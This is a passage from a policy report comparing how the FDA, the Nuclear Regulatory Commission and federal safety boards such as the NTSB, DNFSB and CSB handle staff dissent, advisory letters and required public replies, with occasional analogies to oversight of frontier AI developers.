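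On December 1, 2026, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that Brenner would again run the agency temporarily, and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. An employee who appeals beyond a center director would now be appealing to Brenner, who reportedly intervened in a vaccine decision herself.

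### How often it happens

Famous overrides are a poor guide to ordinary ones, because the ones that turn out badly get the most attention. A few studies have counted disagreements. Andrea MacGregor and colleagues examined the files of 174 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2015, and found documented disagreement among reviewers in 42 (24 percent). Because they studied only approved drugs, the sample excludes any that skeptical reviewers kept from being approved.

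Two studies compared the agency's actions with advisory committee votes, and they point in opposite directions:

| Study | Period and sample | How often the FDA departed from the vote | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) | 2008–2015, 376 voting meetings | 22% | Stricter than the committee in 75% of departures |
| Daval and colleagues (2023) | 2010–2021, 409 meetings on drugs | 12% | Approval followed 97% of favorable votes, but also about a third of unfavorable ones |

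Part of the difference probably comes from timing. The FDA may refuse a drug after a favorable vote, then approve it a year or two later once the company has fixed a manufacturing problem, so a study that follows drugs for longer will count fewer strict departures. It will also count more lenient ones, because a company that loses a vote can return with better data, and approving the drug then isn't really an override. In these studies, the FDA usually followed its committees, but it consulted them less over time. Daval's team counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

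None of these studies measures how often a center director overrules a united staff. Unger wrote in 2016 that, as far as he knew, eteplirsen could be the first case in which a center director had overruled both the review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked. Similar cases involving aducanumab and Elevidys followed within eight years, but the neurology office supported aducanumab and the advisory committee supported Elevidys.

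### Trade-offs or pressure

Woodcock made the best case for overrides at the eteplirsen committee meeting. She said reviewers work hard to avoid approving a drug that doesn't work but often give little thought to the mistake of rejecting one that does, which harms patients who have little say. A statistician is responsible for the analysis and would get no credit for lowering the standard. A center director can compare the two mistakes across many diseases and answers to the public for both. Congress has also told the agency to be flexible about drugs for serious diseases.

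That argument is sound when the staff and the leader agree on the facts and disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. It is weaker when the leader also replaces the staff's reading of the evidence with their own. The eteplirsen decision involved both. Woodcock was entitled to decide that dying children could accept more uncertainty, but whether dystrophin at three parts per thousand of the normal level was likely to help them was a scientific question, and most of the agency's specialists thought it was unlikely to.

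It also depends on the follow-up trial, which is supposed to catch mistaken accelerated approvals. The companies had much less reason to hurry once they could sell their drugs. Sarepta missed its deadline and Biogen abandoned its trial. Elevidys had a trial already under way, so results came quickly, but Marks expanded the approval after the trial missed its main goal. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start such trials before approval, which should help.

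The evidence of pressure is strong, though it doesn't show that pressure decided any of these cases. Unger received 2,792 emails urging him to approve eteplirsen, and more than 50 people registered to speak at the committee meeting. Woodcock had the review team join her in between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. Company officials took complaints about the review directly to her, according to documents described in Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*. Califf nonetheless found "no basis" for the view that patients or other outsiders had unduly influenced her, according to Lincoln Daily News. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18 percent of the FDA drug reviewers who responded said they had felt pressured to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations.

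Pressure can also push toward refusal, and it can come from above the agency. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA commissioner on emergency contraception, and a court later reversed the decision. People can easily see political influence only in the overrides they dislike. Someone who thinks Marks should have deferred to his reviewers on Elevidys but Prasad should not have deferred to his on vaccines, or the reverse, needs a reason other than the outcome.

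### Telling a reasoned override from a bad one

The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the decision was good, because a good decision under uncertainty can end badly. The outcome of approving aducanumab is unknown because Biogen withdrew the drug. The decision file is usually better evidence.

It helps to know when the leader made up their mind. Woodcock announced her intention before her staff had drafted their reviews. They then largely stopped arguing with her, so she lost criticism that might have improved her decision. An AI company's chief executive who announces a launch date before the safety team reports is likely to lose useful criticism in the same way.

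The written reasons should also answer the reviewers' main objection and include everything that influenced the decision. Woodcock's memo answers the objection better than its reputation suggests, since it discusses the science in detail, though Unger thought it never justified the crucial step. But she left out Sarepta's finances, which also influenced her decision. A company's survival may be a legitimate consideration if its other drugs could help patients, but leaders should disclose it so that people can challenge it.

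A late change in the grounds for a decision is a warning sign. The FDA could have gone back to its committee with the amyloid argument, which would have taken a few months. If a developer defends a release with an argument that its reviewers never saw, the reviewers should have a chance to respond before the release goes ahead.

An override should also specify what would reverse it, by what date, and who will act if that date passes. Restricting the approval in the meantime, as Marks first did with Elevidys, limits the damage if the leader is wrong. But the restriction has to stay in place if later results are disappointing, or it only delays full release.

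Finally, someone other than the person who made the override should be able to rule on the substance. In the eteplirsen case, the FDA's long appeal process produced excellent documents but no independent ruling on the substance. OpenAI's board can at least reverse its chief executive on the merits, although dissenters can't require it to review a decision. The FDA does have one advantage over a company, because Woodcock didn't stand to earn anything from the sale of Sarepta's product when she made her contested decision about it.

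## Protected dissent and public expert letters: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Ellis Unger's appeal over eteplirsen ended without a fresh ruling on the science. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, by contrast, a panel of colleagues normally examines an engineer's technical objection and writes down its conclusions. The agency also takes advice from a committee of outside experts, whose reports on new reactors are public by law. Both bodies only advise, and a senior manager or the commissioners who head the agency make the decision.

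### Objecting before the signature

The NRC expects staff who disagree with something to talk to their supervisor first. These conversations have no deadline, and nobody has to keep a record. Under the agency's Open Door Policy, an employee can also take any work concern to any manager.

If talking doesn't help, the next step depends on whether the agency has already taken a position. Several people usually have to agree to a draft safety evaluation or inspection report before a manager signs it, and one who disagrees can file a non-concurrence. Under the directive the NRC approved in November 2020 (NRC, 2020), the employee writes the reasons on a form that accompanies the draft, so the signer can read the objection. The senior executive above the signer is the approver for the process. If the document is going to the commissioners, the form must go with it.

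Managers should adjust the schedule "to the extent possible" and may not hold the objector responsible for a delay. The directive also allows a document to be signed before the non-concurrence is closed, so an objection can slow a decision but won't necessarily stop it.

### The differing professional opinion

Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The submitter describes the agency's position, the opposing view, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course, and alternatives. The submitter also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. This covers most of what a good objection to a safety case needs, but leaves out how confident the submitter is.

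NRC (2023) gives these targets, in business days:

| Stage | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The program manager checks that the issue qualifies | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The submitter and the decision-maker try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Forming a panel | Usually three members, one of them from the submitter's list if there is one | 10 |
| Review | The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
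| Decision | The head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy, rules and gives reasons | 30 |
| Appeal | The executive director for operations, who runs the staff, or the commissioners rule | 77 |

The employee has 15 business days to appeal, so a dispute that uses all the time allowed takes 227 business days, or about 11 months. These time limits are goals, and senior officials can extend them.

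The panel's chair normally comes from another office, and no member should have authority over the submitter. As far as possible, the agency also excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. Before investigating, the panel writes a summary of the issues and sends it to the submitter for agreement, which makes it harder for the agency to answer a point the submitter didn't make. The panel may not consider the submitter's motives or qualifications.

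The decision is less independent than the panel's review, because the person who makes it normally heads the office that produced the disputed document and doesn't have to follow the panel's recommendations. An appeal goes to someone more senior, whose ruling is final. That person can review the technical question but doesn't need to convene a new panel.

The procedure covers only positions that the agency has already adopted. A dissent does not automatically suspend the agency's decision, which stays in effect by default while the dispute lasts. Managers are supposed to act on a dissent that appears to involve an immediate danger, but they decide whether it does. The dissenter must still carry out work that follows from the final decision.

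### Protection and publicity

The directive prohibits reprisals by managers or colleagues and bars managers from marking down an employee's appraisal for taking part. Staff can prepare a dissent during working hours, and can ask a manager to submit it for them so that only that manager knows who wrote it. An employee who suspects retaliation can go to, among others, the agency's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Managers may still pursue a personnel action that they consider unrelated to the dissent, and an employee may struggle to prove a connection.

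Contractors can file a differing professional opinion about their work for the agency, but they can't appeal the decision. They still have a clearer right to a ruling on the substance of their objections than OpenAI's outside evaluators, whose published escalation path covers access and deletions.

The file stays internal while the case is open, although the dissenter can discuss it at a public meeting of the expert committee after coordinating with management. When the case closes, the dissenter can ask the agency to consider publishing the file. The manager who ruled on the dissent has the final say over which parts to release, in consultation with the agency's lawyers. This gives the manager a conflict of interest, which the Freedom of Information Act reduces by letting anyone request the file. The agency keeps case files for 30 years.

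If the agency seeks public comment on a document that is the subject of a published dissent, its notice must refer to the dissent. People outside the agency can then use the dissent in their comments. They can also contest some licensing decisions in hearings before the NRC's licensing boards.

### Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, on the coast of central California, is the state's last working nuclear power plant. In 2008 scientists discovered a fault, the Shoreline, less than a mile from its two reactors. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported in 2011 that the Shoreline and two other nearby faults could shake the reactors harder than the strongest earthquake in the plant's original design (0.4 g, or 40 percent of the acceleration due to gravity).

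Michael Peck, the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, thought the license required PG&E to shut the reactors down until it showed that its safety equipment would survive the stronger shaking. His managers disagreed, arguing that the new estimates fell within the 0.75 g of shaking for which PG&E had already analyzed the plant. That analysis covered the Hosgri, a larger fault that geologists had discovered while the plant was under construction.

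Peck replied that the Hosgri analysis had used more forgiving assumptions and couldn't replace the stricter test. PG&E's actions gave him some support. In 2011 it had asked the NRC to amend its license to clarify which earthquake standard applied, and it later withdrew the request.

The two sides mostly accepted the same estimates of how hard the ground could shake, but they disagreed about what the license required, which more seismology couldn't settle. Someone could reasonably think both that Peck had read the license correctly and that the plant was safe enough to keep running. Under the procedure, the same people decided both questions, and they had an obvious reason to avoid a reading of the license that would close a plant they considered safe.

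Peck filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The panel did not support his conclusion, and the director of the NRC's reactor office ruled against him in May 2014. The Associated Press reported on the dissent that August. The executive director rejected Peck's appeal in September, 14 months after he filed the opinion, and the reactors kept operating throughout. The NRC released the file after the appeal ended.

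The dissent didn't bring about the shutdown Peck wanted, but it let the public read a detailed argument from someone who knew the plant well, along with the agency's answer. The Senate committee that oversees the NRC discussed the matter at a hearing that December, and groups opposed to the plant have since drawn on Peck's argument.

A separate process did more to test whether the plant was safe. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC told every US plant to reassess its earthquake hazard. PG&E's new estimates, submitted in 2015, again exceeded the original design level, so the company had to do a detailed risk study, which the NRC later accepted. The agency had ordered the reassessment before Peck filed his differing professional opinion, so his opinion didn't prompt it. The reassessment also didn't settle his argument about the license.

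### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The NRC's outside experts sit on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose letters are public because the government once kept one secret. In June 1956 the committee wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there wasn't enough information to be confident that a reactor planned near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld the letter and allowed construction to begin. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and required its reports on license applications to be public. The reactor partly melted in 1966 but did not harm the public.

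The Atomic Energy Act now requires the committee to review and report on each application to build or operate a power reactor. According to the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, it must also advise on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. The law allows up to 15 members, whom the commission appoints for four-year terms, but the committee has had about ten in recent years. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), scheduled for May 1, sought a new member and emphasized experience with new reactor designs.

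The committee's members question the NRC's staff and the applicant, mostly in public, and then agree on a letter to the commission. A member who disagrees can attach signed comments, so readers can tell a unanimous recommendation from a contested one. The executive director normally writes back, explaining which recommendations the staff accept and why they reject the others. The committee's advice isn't binding, but the commissioners can't easily deny having received it.

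The committee has also helped to settle a staff dissent. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, began warning about damaged tubes in steam generators, which transfer heat from the reactor's water. Years later the agency asked the committee to act as the review panel. In its 2001 report, the committee found the agency's repair criteria generally adequate but agreed with Hopenfeld that some of the accident analysis needed more work. The current directive lets a panel ask the committee for its views, which is useful when most of the agency's specialists have already taken a side.

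### NuScale

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor whose modules could cool themselves in an emergency without pumps or outside power. The NRC's staff reviewed the design for more than three years, and the committee sent letters about specific problems along the way.

One problem concerned boron, which reactor operators dissolve in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. In NuScale's emergency cooling system, water boils in the core, and the steam condenses elsewhere and flows back. The steam carries almost no boron, so water with very little boron can collect outside the core. If enough of this water entered the core at once, the chain reaction might restart.

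NuScale changed the design in 2020 to mix the water better. In its final report that July, the committee concluded that the reactor could operate without undue risk to the public, but warned that operators recovering from an accident could still push the diluted water into the core. It wanted further analysis of that danger before anyone ran the reactor. The staff published their favorable safety evaluation a month later.

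The committee had also questioned the steam generators, where unstable flow might make the tubes vibrate and wear out. The NRC certified the design in a rule published in January 2023 but left that question open, along with one about a shielding wall and one about leaks from a gas-monitoring system. Anyone who wants to build the reactor has to resolve all three questions first. This is a good way to handle an objection to part of a safety case, since NuScale could rely on the rest of the approval. But a company may invest heavily before anyone learns whether the open problem has an affordable solution.

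A structural engineer on the NRC's staff raised a separate objection in a differing professional opinion, arguing that the reactor building hadn't been shown to be strong enough for the design earthquake. On appeal, the executive director didn't reject the design but partly vindicated the engineer on the reasoning, telling the staff to document their evaluation of how NuScale had averaged stresses in the walls. The staff did so and kept their conclusion.

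Utilities canceled the first planned NuScale plant in November 2023 because of rising costs. The NRC approved a larger version of the reactor in May 2025. It includes extra boron that dissolves into the water during emergency cooling, which addresses the danger the committee had written about. NuScale had its own reasons to solve the problem, so it's hard to know how much the letters contributed to the change.

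### After the 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also told the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule narrowing the role of its advisory committee. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026), a republished copy of the agency's announcement. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that the rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant objections arrive by December 17. The committee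 would still review applications for new reactors. It would no longer consider security, routine radiation protection or emergency planning outside the plant, and would need the commission's approval to start general safety reviews.

The biggest loss may be in license renewals, which let old plants run for another 20 years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1995), every renewal application goes to the committee, and its report is public. The new rule would end this for 85 expected renewals. The commission could still ask the committee for its view of an unusual case, but the agency would decide when an outsider checks its work. Anthropic has similar discretion over its full outside reviews.

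Gayed argues that the committee had become a second regulator that repeated the staff's work and added months to each application. The NRC's estimated savings are modest, at 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal. For all 85 renewals, that comes to about 7,400 hours, compared with 73,100 hours from ending the committee's regular reviews of the agency's safety research. The estimate may miss some of the cost of waiting for a meeting. But a public second opinion on a reactor that may run for 60 or 80 years is well worth two weeks of one person's work.

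The directives on staff dissent predate the order, but conditions around them have changed. A separate order in 2025 excluded a number of agencies from federal labor-relations programs, and that August the NRC removed references to its union agreement from the directive that governs its other directives (NRC, 2025). The 2023 dissent rules list the union's grievance procedure among the remedies for retaliation, so employees may have lost that remedy. In June 2025 the president also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which may make staff less inclined to rely on written protections.

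The 18-month limit also adds pressure, because a manager close to a deadline has less room to adjust the schedule for a non-concurrence. Employees can file a differing professional opinion only after the agency has settled its position, so many may have to object quickly or wait until it is too late.

The dissent files are also useful to Congress. In a September 18 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, along with management's replies and the expert committee's letters. These files would show the lawmakers where the agency's own specialists had seen problems.

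### Do staff trust these channels?

The evidence is patchy, and much of it is old. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, a post by an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, cites an older staff survey in which 69 percent were willing to use the two formal programs and the rest were unwilling or unsure. It is also easier to express willingness in a survey than to put one's name on a dissent.

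NRC staff rarely file non-concurrences. A chart on an NRC poster shows no more than about 25 in any year from 2007 through 2019, at an agency with thousands of employees. The low number could mean that informal discussion settles most disagreements, or that staff expect to lose or to suffer for objecting.

The agency's repeated reviews suggest that the complaints are real. The inspector general examined the differing professional opinion program in 2000, and the following March the NRC appointed managers and a union representative to evaluate it again. The inspector general's later *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define their expectations for the process and explain them clearly to staff. In 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisals and of the "chilling effect", in which employees believe that raising a concern will hurt them. It used the study when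 revising both directives.

A 2019 NRC project then collected staff concerns about both programs and recommended changes. The new rules for rapid resolution and the revised time targets followed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the agency keep matching its effort on each dissent to the issue's safety significance. That would free specialists for serious cases, as long as the managers being challenged don't decide alone which cases are serious.

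Some employees have bypassed the internal system. In 2016 seven NRC electrical engineers, acting as private citizens, petitioned the agency to make plants fix a weakness in their electrical systems or shut down. The petition process is open to anyone and immediately gave them a public filing. Their choice shows that the internal programs didn't offer everything they wanted, though it doesn't prove that they distrusted those programs.

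No reliable figure exists for how often dissents succeed. Counting the published files would be misleading, because when a quick resolution satisfies the submitter, the submitter withdraws the dissent and the NRC keeps the file internal. The public record therefore omits the easiest successes, but it may include hundreds of pages on a long dispute that the submitter lost. The NRC could correct this by publishing the number of dissents each year and how many led to any change, without naming anyone.

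### The value of a channel that rarely changes the decision

A low success rate doesn't prove that the dissent process is failing, because most dissents should lose if the agency usually gets its technical decisions right. The two differing professional opinions described above also had effects without prevailing. Peck's led the agency to explain publicly why it thought a plant near newly studied faults could keep running, and the structural engineer's exposed a gap in the staff's documentation. A better record helps whoever has to reconsider the decision when new evidence arrives.

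The possibility of a dissent may also improve decisions that nobody formally challenges, because a manager who knows that an engineer can demand a panel has a reason to address the engineer's objection beforehand. This effect could be larger than the effect of the dissents themselves, but it is nearly impossible to measure.

The case against such channels is that an agency can hear criticism through them without acting on it. An employee may spend a year on forms and meetings while the disputed decision stays in force, and management can then cite the process as evidence of openness. Colleagues who see enough people go through this and lose may stop raising concerns, leaving the agency worse informed than if it had promised nothing. It would therefore be useful to ask people who have filed a dissent whether the written answer dealt with their actual argument and whether they would file another.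 Their answers would be more informative than the number who won.

A hold would make the process more useful when the harm is irreversible. Eleven months of review can still be worthwhile for a reactor, because the NRC can shut it down if the panel finds a serious problem, but a ruling that late could not undo a release of model weights.

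## Independent boards whose recommendations require a public reply

The NRC's executive director normally answers letters from the agency's outside committee. Statute requires a reply to three other American safety boards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the sites where the government makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents. None of the three can order safety improvements, but when one sends a recommendation to the responsible government department, the head of that department has to answer in writing by a deadline and give reasons for refusing.

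Requiring a public reply to a board's recommendations leaves the decision with the official who has the legal power and the budget to act, but makes it harder for that official to ignore an objection. If an accident follows a refusal, anyone can look up who refused and why.

### What the three laws require

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department intends to adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. An acceptance must include a timetable, and a full or partial refusal must include detailed reasons. The NTSB must publish every recommendation and reply in a free public database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also send Congress a yearly list of those refused and those accepted but not finished, and explain each missed deadline.

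The Secretary only has to promise "to carry out procedures to adopt" a recommendation. In practice, that often means starting work on a regulation, which may never be issued.

Only the Secretary of Transportation has a duty to reply to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and others, but it can only ask them to reply. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* requests a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The board then decides whether the action a recipient has taken or planned is good enough, so a recipient can't close a recommendation by declaring it finished.

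The DNFSB's position is more like that of a frontier AI reviewer. According to the DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016), it advises the Secretary of Energy, who is both the operator and the regulator of the weapons sites, much as a developer rules on its own safety case. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out a longer exchange:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft with its findings and data, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
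2. The board sends the final recommendation and publishes it, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary publishes an answer accepting or rejecting the recommendation, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more days.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report it to committees of both houses of Congress.
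5. The Secretary has 90 days to write a plan for whatever the department has accepted and a year to carry it out, and must explain any longer delay to Congress.

The fourth step is the most useful for settling objections because the Secretary must refuse a recommendation twice to reject it, the second time after reading the board's answer to the first refusal. This step can be slow because the law sets no deadline for the board's part. The Department of Energy's *Report to Congress* (2021) gives the Secretary's final decision, made in October 2021, on a 2020 recommendation about the department's nuclear safety requirements.

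Even when the Secretary accepts a recommendation straight away, the basic time limits add up to about 17 months from draft to completion (30 + 45 + 90 + 365 = 530 days), and the department may need longer. *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer* (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014) describes how the department took about two months to accept a recommendation on emergency preparedness, then told the board that the work would take more than a year. The board had made the recommendation partly because of how the department responded to a truck fire and a radioactive release earlier that year.

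The law has a separate procedure for an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The board skips the draft and comment periods and sends its recommendation to the Secretary and the president at the same time. The Secretary gives the president an opinion, and the president decides. The board must promptly publish the recommendation, subject to secrecy rules, and the president must explain the decision to Congress. The operator therefore doesn't rule on the most serious objections. However, the president has no fixed deadline, and the law doesn't require the site to stop work in the meantime.

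The CSB's reply rule, set by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, is looser. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 180 days to tell the board whether the agency will start a rulemaking or issue orders to carry out the recommendation, in full or in part. The agency must explain any decision to refuse, to do only part of what the board asked, or to depart from the board's timetable. The Secretary of Labor has the same duty for recommendations about workplace safety.

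### What an acceptance rate counts

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has long reported that recipients acted on over 80 percent of them. The 80 percent figure covers all recipients, including companies with no legal duty to reply, so it doesn't measure the effect of requiring a reply.

The acceptance rate also depends on whether the board counts open recommendations. Suppose a board has made 100 recommendations. It has closed 60 because the recipient did enough and 15 because the recipient didn't, and 25 are still open. The acceptance rate is 80 percent of closed recommendations but 60 percent of all recommendations. A recipient that keeps promising action can avoid an "unacceptable" rating for years, and if it eventually does the work, the board counts a success.

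The other two boards' figures aren't comparable. The CSB has reported closing more than four-fifths of its roughly 1,000 recommendations, but it can close a recommendation because the plant has shut down or the recipient has refused. The DNFSB has issued only about 60 formal recommendations since 1989, and the Secretary has accepted most of them. It raises many more concerns in ordinary letters, so it may save formal recommendations for problems the department is likely to admit.

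Recipients seem to care how many recommendations they complete. The Department of Transportation publicized its progress on the NTSB's list in a press release, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012).

### The cargo hold fire on ValuJet Flight 592

In February 1988 a drum of undeclared chemicals started a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet approaching Nashville. The crew landed and everyone escaped. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the Transportation Department, didn't require them in holds of that type. The FAA reasoned that such holds were nearly airtight, so a fire would use up the oxygen and go out. But the chemicals included hydrogen peroxide, which gives off oxygen.

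That October the NTSB recommended detectors and extinguishers for these holds. The FAA studied the idea but ended the work in 1993 after concluding that the benefits wouldn't justify the cost. The NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire minutes after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its hold contained expired oxygen generators, most of them unused, which a maintenance contractor had packed without safety caps and wrongly labeled as empty. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to require detectors and extinguishers among the probable causes, along with failures by the contractor and the airline. The board thought extinguishers might not have put out so fierce a fire, but that slowing it and warning the pilots early would probably have given them time to land. In 1998 the FAA required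 the equipment and gave airlines three years to install it.

The FAA answered the recommendation and gave a reason that others could check. The weak point was its estimate of how often such a fire would happen, because the Nashville fire had shown that cargo could supply the oxygen that the hold was meant to cut off. Nobody outside the agency had the authority to reject that estimate. The case is striking partly because of hindsight, since most refused recommendations aren't followed by a disaster. But a refusal based on a forecast should include a date for checking the forecast, and the FAA set no such date when it decided to drop the rule.

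Other recommendations have taken much longer to carry out. After a 1969 train collision in Connecticut killed four people, the NTSB called for equipment that stops a train automatically when its crew makes a mistake. Congress required the equipment on many lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25, and the railroads finished installing it in December 2020. By the NTSB's count, the equipment could have prevented more than 150 accidents that together killed about 300 people.

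The CSB recommended a workplace standard for combustible dust in 2006. A dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers in 2008. The Labor Department began work on a standard the next year but abandoned it in 2017.

### Who decides what the board may see

The DNFSB has had a legal right to information since Congress created it, but it spent almost four years arguing with the Energy Department about what that right covered. In May 2018 the department issued an order on how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. The order treated some lower-hazard facilities as outside the board's oversight and allowed staff to withhold documents about pending decisions. The board objected and held public hearings.

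In December 2019 Congress mostly sided with the board. It changed the board's statutory right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the Secretary has given a facility. The same amendment barred the board from publishing material that other laws protect, including the department's internal deliberations. The board and the department still needed a written agreement, which they signed in February 2022, to settle how this would work day to day.

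This is a sensible trade, because a reviewer who can't publish a document can still use it to judge whether an argument holds. METR accepted something similar when Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind its October assessment. The difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their reviewers see, and those reviewers can't ask a legislature to correct the terms during a review.

### Empty seats and proposed closures

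A board can lose its power to make recommendations even if its legal duties don't change. The CSB has five seats. EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that also audits the CSB, reported that only two had confirmed members as of November 2025. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, explained that both members must agree before the board can act, because a tie counts as no action. If one left, the other could approve the budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. The board hasn't had all five members since 2011.

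The Chemical Safety Board's third member resigned in July 2025, and the terms of the other two end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’*. Unless the president nominates replacements and the Senate confirms them, the EPA may soon have no recommendations from the board to answer. The DNFSB is vulnerable too, since the 2016 text of its law sets a quorum of three members, although fewer can hold hearings.

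The White House has also tried to close the CSB. Fisher Phillips' *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down*, a law firm's summary, gives the administration's reasons: the board duplicates the work of other agencies and "recommends policies that they have no authority to create or enforce". The second reason would apply to any board that can only make recommendations, and Congress withheld that authority on purpose. The first is stronger, because the EPA and the Labor Department do investigate chemical accidents. But an outside board can criticize those agencies' rules more easily than the agencies can.

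Congress has kept the board open so far. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) reported that lawmakers funded it again that winter, and Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* put the amount at $14 million. The president's budget for the following year again proposed no funding for it. The board's two members have kept criticizing the government anyway. In a public letter, they called the administration's plan to loosen chemical disaster rules "a significant step backwards", according to an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*.

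### Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2026, members of many federal boards could expect to serve out their terms because Congress had allowed the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners without claiming any such reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

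On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three (*Trump v. Slaughter*). It held that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, and it overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice. The same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal at will because of the central bank's distinct history.

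The ruling appeared to leave an opening for boards that only give advice. The Court wrote that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule, but it didn't define the limits of that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what the Court did count as executive, and making recommendations is not included: making rules for private parties, judging cases inside the agency and suing on the government's behalf. An earlier appeals ruling, described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025), suggested that only purely advisory agencies might keep removal protections.

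Alvin Brown, a former NTSB member, has already tested that opening in court and lost. The White House fired him in May 2025 in an email that gave no reason. In Democracy Forward's *Brown v. Trump amended complaint* (2025), his lawyers argued that NTSB members don't wield substantial executive power. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on October 31, 2026, holding that they do and that the president can therefore remove them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. She also dismissed a companion suit over the seat, which had gone to someone else. The docket listed no appeal by mid-November.

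The NTSB was not an ideal test because, besides making recommendations, it can demand evidence from companies and hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended. The DNFSB has a better claim to be purely advisory, since its recommendations go to another part of the government. But a government lawyer could answer that its right to enter facilities and demand information is also an executive power.

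The decision doesn't affect the duty to reply. The Secretary of Transportation must still answer the NTSB within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the NTSB must make the answer public. But members who expect to lose their jobs may write fewer recommendations that embarrass the administration, and the public would not know what they had left out. Congress can still require a minimum number of members or votes before a board acts, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the NTSB already has such a quorum rule. That rule gives the Senate some leverage over appointments, but it also lets the president stop a board from acting by firing enough of its members. The ruling concerns the federal Constitution's division of powers, so states may still be able to protect the members of their own boards.

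### Would the design work for frontier AI?

People have proposed boards like these for software and AI for a decade. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review important systems before use, monitor them afterward and investigate failures. The AI Safety Board proposed in the Senate would be part of the Commerce Department.

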